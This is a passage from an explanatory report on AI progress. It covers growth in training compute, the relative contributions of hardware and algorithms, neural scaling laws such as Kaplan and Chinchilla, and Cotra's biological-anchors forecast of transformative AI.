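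Data centers are easier to observe. The largest one known, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as a unit. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of about 3.3-fold a year.

The world's supply of new chips is growing more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rose about 6-fold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

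Training compute can grow faster than the chip supply for a time if training runs last longer or if the leading developers take a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples, a 20% share becomes about 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips.

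### Predictions that growth would stop

Forecasters have often expected growth to end soon. In 2022, Lohn and Musser wrote for CSET, a Georgetown University research center, that a slowdown was coming and might already have begun. Their reasons were that training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and very large runs were difficult to engineer. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later judged that growth had been slower since the start of the decade and that demand for the largest models seemed to be weakening.

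| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Brockman, 2018: five more years of doubling every 3.4 months, a 200,000-fold rise | The largest known run grew about 100-fold by March 2023 |
| Carey, 2018: that rate can last 3.5 to 10 years at most | It ended almost immediately, well before the money ran out |
| Lyzhov, 2021: the trend is already over | Correct for the 3.4-month rate, but GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much computation as GPT-3 |
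| Lohn and Musser, 2022: a slowdown is near or has begun | Growth of 4-fold to 5-fold a year continued until at least 2025 |

The skeptics were right that the 2018 rate could not last, but those who thought costs would soon stop growth underestimated how much companies would pay. Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion, well above the $20 billion Carey took as a company's limit for one experiment. However, the data center can serve many training runs and customers, so Amazon does not have to justify the whole cost with a single run.

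### Limits from time, power and money

Longer training runs will probably be the first source of compute growth to end. Epoch AI puts the limit at about nine months per run, because chips and algorithms keep improving and a developer who starts a very long run can lose to one who waits for better ones. The 90% interval for when the leading developers reach that limit is August 2025 to September 2029. If run length, which has been growing 1.4-fold a year, then stops growing and nothing replaces it, total growth in training compute will fall from 5-fold a year to about 3.6-fold.

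In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that four other constraints would allow by the end of the decade.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts, spread over several US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of words, images or sound) | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
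| Delays as signals pass through the network | Not a matter of supply | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP was likely to be possible by 2030, and that power would be the tightest constraint. It estimated the power needed by starting from Meta's Llama 3.1, which trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But chips should become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic should halve the power needed, and training for three times as long would cut it to a third. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts. All US data centers together used about 20 gigawatts on average in 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) instead extrapolates the growth of the largest AI computers, and projects that the leading one in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and have a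 hardware cost of $200 billion.

Training compute would still reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030 if its growth after Grok 4 slowed noticeably, to about 3-fold a year.

Construction time may also slow the growth of training compute. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, but buying tens of thousands takes about six months, building a large data center takes one to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year of waiting. On that basis, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. Spending has not slowed yet. OpenAI's spending on computing slightly more than doubled in the year to mid-2025, and Brockman has testified that it would triple in 2026, to $50 billion.

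Money is the hardest limit on training compute to overcome. Epoch AI expects worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, this spending would have to more than double each year for training compute to grow 4-fold a year. Epoch AI thinks that is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

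If spending instead levels off, developers can keep adding chips for some years, but the computing power they buy each year will grow only as fast as price-performance improves. A 1,000-fold increase takes a little over four years at 5-fold growth a year, but 17 years at 49%. A forecaster who thinks advanced AI needs 1,000 times today's training compute therefore has to predict how long investors will keep increasing their spending.

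## How much progress came from compute and how much from algorithms

Better algorithms and more computation both improved AI systems after 2012. Taken together, the best-known estimates imply that algorithms account for between a fifth and two-fifths of the progress since then, cheaper chips for about an eighth, and heavier use of chips for the rest. These shares are less certain than they appear, because many algorithms help only with a lot of computation, and researchers find them by running experiments that use it.

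### Fixing the level of performance

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by picking a level of performance, such as a certain error rate, and tracking how much computation the best methods need to reach it. If a task takes 8 × 10^18 FLOP one year and 10^18 FLOP three years later, algorithms have become eight times as efficient, and a developer with the same chips can do what would once have taken eight times as many. Multiplying training compute by this gain gives effective compute.

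Before deep learning, most of the evidence came from other parts of computer science. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covered logic problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems and machine learning. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, or about a third to a half of the total. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, and hardware seems to explain around half of that. Some planning algorithms doubled in speed every year, while programs for logic problems improved by 5% to 15% a year.

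Grace warns that people tend to report on problems that are improving quickly, so these rates are probably too high for algorithms in general. She doesn't divide progress in machine learning between compute and algorithms. Accuracy was rising more and more slowly in many areas of machine learning, though progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up.

### The falling cost of AlexNet's accuracy

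For *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown trained open-source versions of well-known image networks and counted the FLOP each used before it matched their copy of AlexNet. Matching AlexNet took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, so the computation needed halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made chips 11 times as efficient over those seven years.

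The savings came partly from needing fewer passes through the training images and partly from using less computation per pass. GoogLeNet, the 2014 ImageNet winner, needed one-eleventh as many passes as AlexNet, but each pass took 2.6 times as much computation, so total computation fell by a factor of 4.3. EfficientNet, the most efficient network of 2019, needed 1/22 as many passes as AlexNet and half as much computation per pass.

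The 44-fold saving depends on small choices about training. The last third of AlexNet's training raised its accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, and if training had stopped before that, the saving would be 30-fold. Changing how quickly the weights adjust during training often made the newer networks look two to four times as efficient. Other tasks also improved at different rates. In translation, the computation needed fell 61-fold in three years.

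The method also leaves out the progress made when a system first reaches a level of performance. Nobody knows how much computation the image recognition methods of 2011 would have needed to match AlexNet, so the method doesn't count AlexNet's own advance. Hernandez and Brown think that omissions like this could amount to a further 100-fold gain or more.

### Dividing the credit in computer vision

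*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) showed that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the chosen level of performance. In the paper's model, the computation needed to get 60% of ImageNet labels right on the first guess halves about every eight months, while the computation needed to get 88% right halves every 20 days. Older networks could reach an easy target with somewhat more computation but might never reach a hard one, so newer algorithms look much better when the target is hard.

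"Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" fitted one formula to published results from many image networks. The formula predicts accuracy from training compute, the number of training images and the year of publication. If newer networks do better with the same compute and data, the improvement is attributed to algorithms. By this measure, the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

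The researchers used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit for an improvement. Suppose an old network classifies 60% of images correctly. More computation alone would raise that to 70%, better algorithms alone would raise it to 75%, and both together would raise it to 80%. If computation comes first, computation and algorithms each add 10 points. If algorithms come first, they add 15 points and computation adds 5. Averaging over both orders credits algorithms with 12.5 points and computation with 7.5.

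Algorithms accounted for an estimated 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a network of the type that won the ImageNet competition in 2015. From ResNet-50 to ViT-e, a much larger later network, the estimated shares were 41% for compute, 34% for algorithms and 25% for data. Across all the pairs of networks compared, the share for algorithms ranged from about 25% to 70% and was generally higher in the early years.

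### Language models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used a similar approach on 231 models from 2012 to 2023, measuring how well each predicted the next piece of a text. Its formula assumes that each year of progress has the same effect as multiplying a model's size and the amount of its training text by constant factors. The computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

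| Study | Task | Time to halve the computation needed | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet | 16 months | 1.7× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 9 months (4 to 25) | 2.5× (1.4× to 8×) |
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |

Ho and colleagues calculate that better algorithms improved language models from 2014 to 2023 by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in computation would have. But errors in the yearly rate compound, so over ten years their interval for that rate gives anything from about a 300-fold to a 100-million-fold gain.

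"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the transformer, introduced in 2017, reduced the computation needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 7.2, with an uncertainty range of 3.3 to 46. That equals nearly two years of algorithmic progress at the average rate. The paper's Shapley analysis attributes 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets, and 5% to 40% to algorithms. The share for algorithms was 41% between typical networks of 2012 and 2016, but only 7% between an early transformer and GPT-3.

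The 22,000-fold saving is an extrapolation, because researchers did not train 2014 designs at the scale of 2023. No comparison in the data shows a saving close to that size. Larger models and newer techniques tended to arrive together, so their effects are hard to separate. The estimate also counts better training text as an improvement in algorithms.

More recent estimates still vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives roughly 2-fold to 6-fold a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer figure of about 6-fold for modern models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) credits the leading models' progress mainly to compute, which grew close to 5,000-fold, while algorithms shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. But developers also have their own methods, and the compute they need to reach a given ability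 differs by up to 61-fold.

### A worked decomposition

Compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply, so each input's share of the total is its share of the orders of magnitude. Hernandez and Brown combined OpenAI's 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs with the 25-fold gain in efficiency they had measured by 2018:

300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

On these figures, compute contributed 5.5 orders of magnitude and algorithms 1.4, or 80% and 20% of the combined gain. Moore's law alone would have increased compute sixfold over the 61 months that OpenAI's figure covers. The remaining factor of 50,000 came from using more chips, running them longer and spending more. The table shows the same calculation for language models, using the figures from Ho and colleagues and their estimate that training compute grew a million-fold.

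| Source of growth | Largest experiments, 2012 to 2018 | Language models, 2014 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware, at the pace of Moore's law | 6× (0.8 orders of magnitude, 11%) | 32× (1.5, 15%) |
| More chips, longer runs and higher spending | 50,000× (4.7, 69%) | 31,000× (4.5, 43%) |
| Better algorithms | 25× (1.4, 20%) | 22,000× (4.3, 42%) |
| Total effective compute | 7.5 million× (6.9) | 22 billion× (10.3) |

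Cheaper hardware has the smallest share in both columns, but both calculations start after the switch to GPUs. If a 2012 graphics card gave about 13 times as much computation per dollar as an ordinary processor, counting that gain would add 1.1 orders of magnitude to the first column and raise the hardware share from 11% to about 23%.

The split between compute and algorithms is much less certain than the table suggests. Based on the interval for language models, the share for algorithms could be from 30% to 57%. These are shares of effective compute, not of usefulness or intelligence, and the last tenfold increase in effective compute may matter far more than the first.

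### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) searched small models for the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold figure and could not find most of them. They changed one feature of a small transformer at a time and measured how much computation it then needed to reach the same error. Most improvements cut computation by less than half. At small scale, a modern transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold reduction, so the improvements partly overlap.

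The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues set a lower error target, the transformer's saving in compute rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. They extended these trends to the compute that notable models used in 2023.

| Change | Saving at 2023 scale | Share of orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× | 16% |
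| Other improvements | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the gain, and both matter much more in large models than in small ones. The total gain implies savings of about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold in the earlier study of language models. With 10^16 FLOP of compute, a developer might have gained only 20-fold from all these algorithms, which is less than the gain from a decade of Moore's law.

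The 352-fold figure comes from a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, half as many as AlexNet, and a small error in how fast the LSTM improves with size would change the figure considerably. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that LSTMs might do better if researchers tuned them as thoroughly as they have tuned transformers.

Their results also show that the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. For example, a series of ever larger transformers might all include an improvement that halves the computation needed. Compared with an LSTM, their efficiency seems to grow 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as the models get larger. Compared with a plain transformer, they are always twice as efficient, so the growth is zero. All of the apparent progress comes from adding compute,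 since the algorithm stays the same throughout the series.

If this is right, much of the credit that the decomposition gives to algorithms should go to compute, or at least be shared between the two. If training compute had stayed at its 2017 level, most of the transformer's later advantage would never have appeared. But researchers might then have looked for different algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that they found methods suited to large scale because compute was growing, and that with fixed compute they might have kept finding better ways to use small training runs.

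### Moore's law and the number of researchers

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, argue that Moore's law has been the dominant driver of progress. They borrow a standard formula from economics:

output = productivity × computing^0.2 × researchers^0.8

The exponents, 0.8 for researchers and 0.2 for computing, come from US statistics on research companies, which spend about 80% of the value they add on staff. Doubling the researchers raises output by 74%, while doubling the computers raises it by only 15%. Computing has still contributed more to growth in output because it has grown so much faster. It doubles about every two years, so it grows 32-fold in a decade, which doubles output (32^0.2 = 2). AI papers and patents have also doubled every ten years. The number of researchers would have to grow 2.4-fold in a decade to contribute as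 much as computing.

This fits the long history of papers and patents better than it fits the deep learning era. Scores on machine learning tests, combined into an index, doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk assume that a constant share of all computers goes to AI, and they suggest that their data therefore understate the growth of computing for AI. If computing for AI doubled every six months, as training compute did, the formula would predict a doubling of output every 2.5 years, close to the observed rate. But most of that faster growth came from buying more chips, so the better fit weakens the case for Moore's law in particular.

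The exponents are also a weak point, because what companies pay researchers may not reflect how much researchers contribute to AI. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 had less one-sided views, giving all the inputs fairly similar weight.

### Algorithms come from experiments

Even perfect measurements could not fully separate compute from algorithms, because researchers use compute to find algorithms. In a 2013 email that Grace quotes, Yann LeCun described AlexNet as his "good old convolutional net" with a few tricks. He credited its success to very efficient GPU code, which let the team train a network in about a week and spend eight months testing tricks and settings. Those tricks would count as algorithmic progress, although the team might not have found them on slower machines.

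Some of the growth in compute has also depended on better algorithms. Developers can use thousands of chips for one training run only because researchers worked out how to divide the work among them.

Some later algorithms would have helped in 1989 even without faster machines, while others would have looked like failures. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who took a digit-reading network that LeCun had built in 1989 and added modern methods. These cut its error rate by more than half without extra data or a larger network. But a tiny transformer given the same amount of computation performed poorly.

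### The "bitter lesson"

Richard Sutton, known for his work on learning by trial and error, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods which make use of computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In his account, researchers add their own understanding of a problem because it helps in the short term and is satisfying. Over time the gains level off, and the added knowledge makes the program too complicated to benefit from faster machines. Then a simpler method that relies on search or learning overtakes the program.

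Rich Sutton's examples in "The Bitter Lesson" are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Chess researchers had tried to encode expert understanding, but the program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and more on computation.

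The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people design convolutional networks to recognize an object wherever it appears in an image, an ability that would take vastly more computation to learn from scratch. People also choose the network's structure and label its training images, so in his view deep learning moves the human effort elsewhere instead of removing it. Dynamically Typed's *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson* quotes another critic, who says that researchers discard 99% of the many ideas they try, but the surviving 1% matter as much as the computation.

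The gains from better algorithms show that Brooks was right that human design matters. His practical objections have held up less well. He thought that only very large companies could afford such training and that progress made this way was unsustainable, but the cost of the largest training runs has more than doubled every year since. He also expected the slowing of Moore's law to make the problem worse, but GPU price-performance has kept doubling about every two years.

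Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation. That explanation is too narrow for the years after 2012, when rising spending contributed much more than falling prices. His claim that the algorithms that win are those that can use more computation has better support, since the transformer accounts for most of the measured gain in language models and its advantage grows with scale. On this reading, human ideas still matter, but the most valuable ones let researchers use more computation.

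### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that an idea can succeed because it suits the hardware and software of its time, even if it is no better than the alternatives. Unsuitable hardware can also make a good idea look like a failure and delay progress.

Neural networks looked like a failure until researchers ran them on GPUs, which were less suited to support vector machines. AlexNet's win therefore proves only that neural networks were the best method available for that hardware, not that they were the best possible method.

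*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) argues that GPUs sped up progress by concentrating effort on a method that already worked on them, but that chips designed for transformers may now hold back methods that need different hardware. Nobody can say how much this has slowed progress, because that would require knowing how well neglected methods would have done with comparable hardware and effort.

### Deep learning without gaming GPUs

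If nobody had developed GPUs for video games, deep learning would probably have arrived later, but the evidence supports very different estimates of how much later. If the price of computing halves every two years, the 13-fold advantage of a 2012 graphics card over a CPU implies a delay of about seven years, or four to twelve depending on how efficiently the CPU code runs.

Better algorithms could have shortened the wait. If researchers had kept halving the computation needed for AlexNet's accuracy every 16 months, the overall cost would have halved about every ten months. Ordinary processors would then have caught up in three years. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the researchers who found those algorithms had GPUs and were building on AlexNet's success.

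A rich laboratory might not have had to wait at all. Google's 2011 network, which used 16,000 cores and no GPUs, had already beaten the best earlier result on ImageNet's 22,000 categories. In his email, LeCun dismissed Google's project as "totally passé" beside AlexNet, but if GPUs had not existed, it might have persuaded the field.

Without GPUs, the ideas that improved on AlexNet would probably have come more slowly and from fewer places. Krizhevsky could have trained only two or three networks a year on an ordinary processor, and most university groups could not have rented a thousand machines to speed up training.

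A 13-fold handicap would have mattered less once large companies were willing to spend heavily. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, so less than two years of growth would have made up the difference. But chip makers have since redesigned GPUs for neural networks, so the handicap might have grown if nobody had made similar chips for another purpose. Companies could have designed AI chips from scratch, but they would have had little reason to before there was evidence that neural networks worked well.

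A firm figure would require knowing whether Google would have turned to labeled images sooner, how many failed experiments researchers needed, and who would have paid for parallel chips if gamers had not. The estimates of three to twelve years are for the delay to a cheap version of AlexNet, not to advanced AI. After a late start, researchers could have caught up faster, or years could have passed in which few people thought the method was worth funding.

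## 2017 to 2022: scaling laws and forecasts built on compute

In 2012 Krizhevsky and colleagues predicted that faster GPUs and more data would improve AlexNet's results, without saying by how much. From 2017 other researchers measured how quickly networks improve with scale and found that simple formulas, called scaling laws, described the improvement well. These laws let developers predict a language model's error before training it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, also used them in a 2020 forecast that put the arrival of transformative AI at around 2050.

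### What ten times the data does

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks on samples of data that ranged in size by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The team, at the Chinese company Baidu, covered translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition, and used about 50 years of GPU time. For each sample they searched for the model size that worked best. The errors followed a power law:

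error = *a* × (number of examples)^(−*b*)

Under a power law, every tenfold increase in data cuts the error by the same proportion. The exponent *b* sets that proportion.

| Task | Exponent *b* | Fall in error with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 14% |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 19% |
| Translation | 0.128 | 26% |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% |
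| ImageNet, top-1 error | 0.309 | 51% |
| ImageNet, top-5 error | 0.488 | 67% |

Most earlier theory had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but real networks learned more slowly than that. Language looked especially unpromising because halving the error in word prediction would take about 39,000 times as much text, while halving the top-1 error on ImageNet would take about nine times as many images.

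Better designs lowered the error without changing the exponent. In word prediction, two quite different kinds of network had almost identical exponents. If that holds generally, a forecaster can extend the line without knowing which design researchers will use next. But the line does not hold for all amounts of data. With fewer than about 25 images per category, networks did little better than guessing, and Hestness and colleagues expected errors to level off eventually as data grew, partly because some labels are wrong.

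### OpenAI's scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended this approach to model size and compute. Working mainly at OpenAI, they trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens.

The researchers measured each model's average loss over a large amount of text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 10% means a loss of 2.3, and 20% means 1.6.

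| What limits the model | Exponent | Fall in loss with twice as much | Fall in loss with ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Amount of text | 0.095 | 6% | 20% |
| Training compute | 0.050 | 3% | 11% |

Design details mattered much less. Varying the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent.

The formula for compute, with *C* in petaflop/s-days, is:

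loss = (3.1 × 10^8 / *C*)^0.050

Training with one petaflop/s-day of compute gives a loss of 2.66, and training with ten gives 2.37, which is 11% lower. The typical probability of the correct token rises from 7% to a little over 9%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute, which is roughly the factor by which training compute grew in the decade after AlexNet.

The trend held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their formulas would start to contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, so the trend had to break by then. They had no theory for why the laws worked, so they had no good way to tell when to trust them.

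### GPT-3 as a test

OpenAI soon tested the trend on a much larger model. For *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight versions of GPT-3, with 125 million to 175 billion weights. The largest had a similar design to its predecessor, GPT-2, but more than 100 times as many weights, so any improvement came mostly from scale. The loss stayed close to the trend as compute increased by roughly another factor of 100.

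Brown and colleagues also expected larger models to be better at learning from examples in their input, with no further training. On TriviaQA, a quiz of general knowledge, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as would fit in its input. The last score beat those of models trained specifically for the quiz that also answered from memory. On most tasks, larger models gained more from the examples. GPT-3 still did badly on some reading tests and at judging whether one statement follows from another.

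For some people, GPT-3 made scaling look dependable. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarizes a discussion in which one participant said the growth in abilities "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". Several others expected the growth to continue well beyond GPT-3. The participants had come to discuss large language models, so they may not have been typical of AI researchers, whose median forecast date for HLMI barely moved between 2016 and 2022.

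### Why the advice on data changed

Training a transformer takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, so with a fixed amount of compute, a developer who doubles the size of the model must halve the training text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should use 5.4 times as many weights but only 1.9 times as much text. Developers did something close to this, training GPT-3, DeepMind's 280-billion-weight Gopher and a 530-billion-weight model from Microsoft and Nvidia on about 300 billion tokens each.

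In late 2021, *Scaling Language Models* reported that Gopher did worse on many tests than expected from the trend in smaller models. Either Gopher needed more training or the trend was weakening.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that large language models of the time were trained on too little text for their size. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Three analyses all suggested increasing model size and training text about equally, so with ten times the compute, both should grow roughly 3.2 times. To test this, the DeepMind team trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the weights and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test.

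Their formula for the loss has three parts. The first is a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second shrinks as the number of weights *N* grows, and the third shrinks as the number of tokens *D* grows. With constants that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later corrected, it is:

loss = 1.817 + 482 / *N*^0.348 + 2,085 / *D*^0.366

| | Gopher | Chinchilla | Chinchilla scaled up tenfold |
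|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Floor | 1.817 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 | 0.055 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.132 | 0.075 | 0.049 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 | 1.92 |

Gopher's limited training text added more than twice as much to its loss as its limited size did. By this formula, a model with a good balance of size and training text could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

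The last column also shows that ten times the compute lowers Chinchilla's total loss by only 3% but removes a third of the loss above the floor. Kaplan and colleagues' formula, which has no floor, would predict a fall of 11%.

Researchers still disagree about why the two studies gave different advice. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the training schedule Kaplan's team used, which they thought had made short training runs look worse than they should. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed most of the difference to how Kaplan's team measured model size. The team had not counted the weights that turn tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small model. When Pearce and Song simulated small models with Hoffmann's formula and left out those weights, they got almost the same advice as Kaplan's team. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling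 Language Models with Momentum* (2026) cites another study that attributes the difference to both the counting and the training settings.

Hoffmann and colleagues also made a mistake. The software for their third method stopped too early, as Besiroglu and colleagues found. The method's published constants implied about 70 tokens per weight, but the corrected ones give about 20, in line with the other two methods and Chinchilla itself. This ratio may not hold for the largest models, since *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula whose recommended ratio differs from Chinchilla's by up to 100-fold at that scale.

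### Loss and ability

Scaling laws predict loss, but timelines depend on what AI can do. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in loss could hide sudden changes in ability. *Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of writing computer code from a description, which GPT-3 and its descendants could do but smaller models could barely do.

Loss and benchmark performance are only loosely connected. Chinchilla's predicted loss was 1.3% lower than Gopher's, but it gave about a fifth fewer wrong answers on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects (32.4%, compared with Gopher's 40.0%). It still did slightly worse than Gopher in college mathematics and formal logic. In 2021, 73 experienced forecasters had predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022.

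A forecaster could therefore predict the loss of a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute without knowing whether it could do a scientist's job. Cotra tried to estimate how much compute a model would need to do that job, using the human brain as a guide.

### The biological anchors model

In a 2020 draft report, Cotra tried to estimate when a developer could afford to train a model whose copies would together change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, the first step is to estimate how much training compute such a model would need with 2020 algorithms. Cotra considered six possible answers, called anchors.

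| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Median requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10^28 |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 |
| Genome | A network with as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 |
| Medium-horizon network | The brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 |
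| Long-horizon network | The brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 |

The three network anchors assume that the model does about as much computation per second of experience as the brain. Cotra estimated how many weights such a network would have, then used scaling laws and theory to estimate how many training examples it would need. The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. A second may be enough for predicting the next word, but it could take months for planning a research project. Cotra named the horizon as her largest source of uncertainty.

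She gave the network anchors a combined 65% of the weight, the evolution and genome anchors 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. She reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six anchors were much too low.

The next step was to estimate when a developer could pay for that much compute. Cotra made three assumptions:

- Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.
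- The price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it was a million times lower.
- Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output.

Cotra combined these with the anchors and estimated that the necessary compute had about an 8% chance of being affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

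### Changing one input

Cotra later estimated that a dollar would buy 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP in 2025, as Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. At that price, $1 billion buys 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP. Training the medium-horizon network takes about eight million times as much. A simplified calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency and the compute a dollar buys each double every two and a half years, and that spending doubles every two years. Effective compute then grows about 2.5-fold a year and reaches the required amount in about 18 years.

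| Change to the calculation | Year the training run becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| None | 2043 |
| Short-horizon network, 10^32 FLOP | 2036 |
| Long-horizon network, 10^37 FLOP | 2049 |
| Spending doubles every 8.4 years | 2050 |
| Algorithms become three times as efficient every year | 2034 |

A requirement 300 times larger delays the date by only six or seven years, much as large errors in estimates of the brain had a modest effect on Moravec's forecast. Errors in growth rates matter more because they compound. The calculation leaves out Cotra's limits on spending and algorithmic progress, which would delay the later dates further.

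### The 2022 revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She now thought that less capable AI could be transformative, and that training with short horizons might be enough to produce it. AI had also progressed faster than she expected.

She also corrected her hardware figures. Hadshar's summary lists newer chips that were two to three times as powerful, discounts that made computing two to three times cheaper for large companies, and better use of each chip's top speed. Together these make computing 6 to 14 times cheaper than she had assumed. In the simplified calculation, that accounts for only two or three years of the ten-year shift, so most of it must have come from her other reasons. Some of the evidence suggested longer timelines, and she lowered her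 estimate of the chance of a $1 billion training run by 2025.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that we cannot predict when AI will arrive by comparing it with the brain, because the compute a task needs depends on the method, and an AI need not work like a brain or learn the way evolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the kind of change he expected with the airplane, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could in 1920. A model that treats new ideas as a steady gain in efficiency cannot represent such a change.

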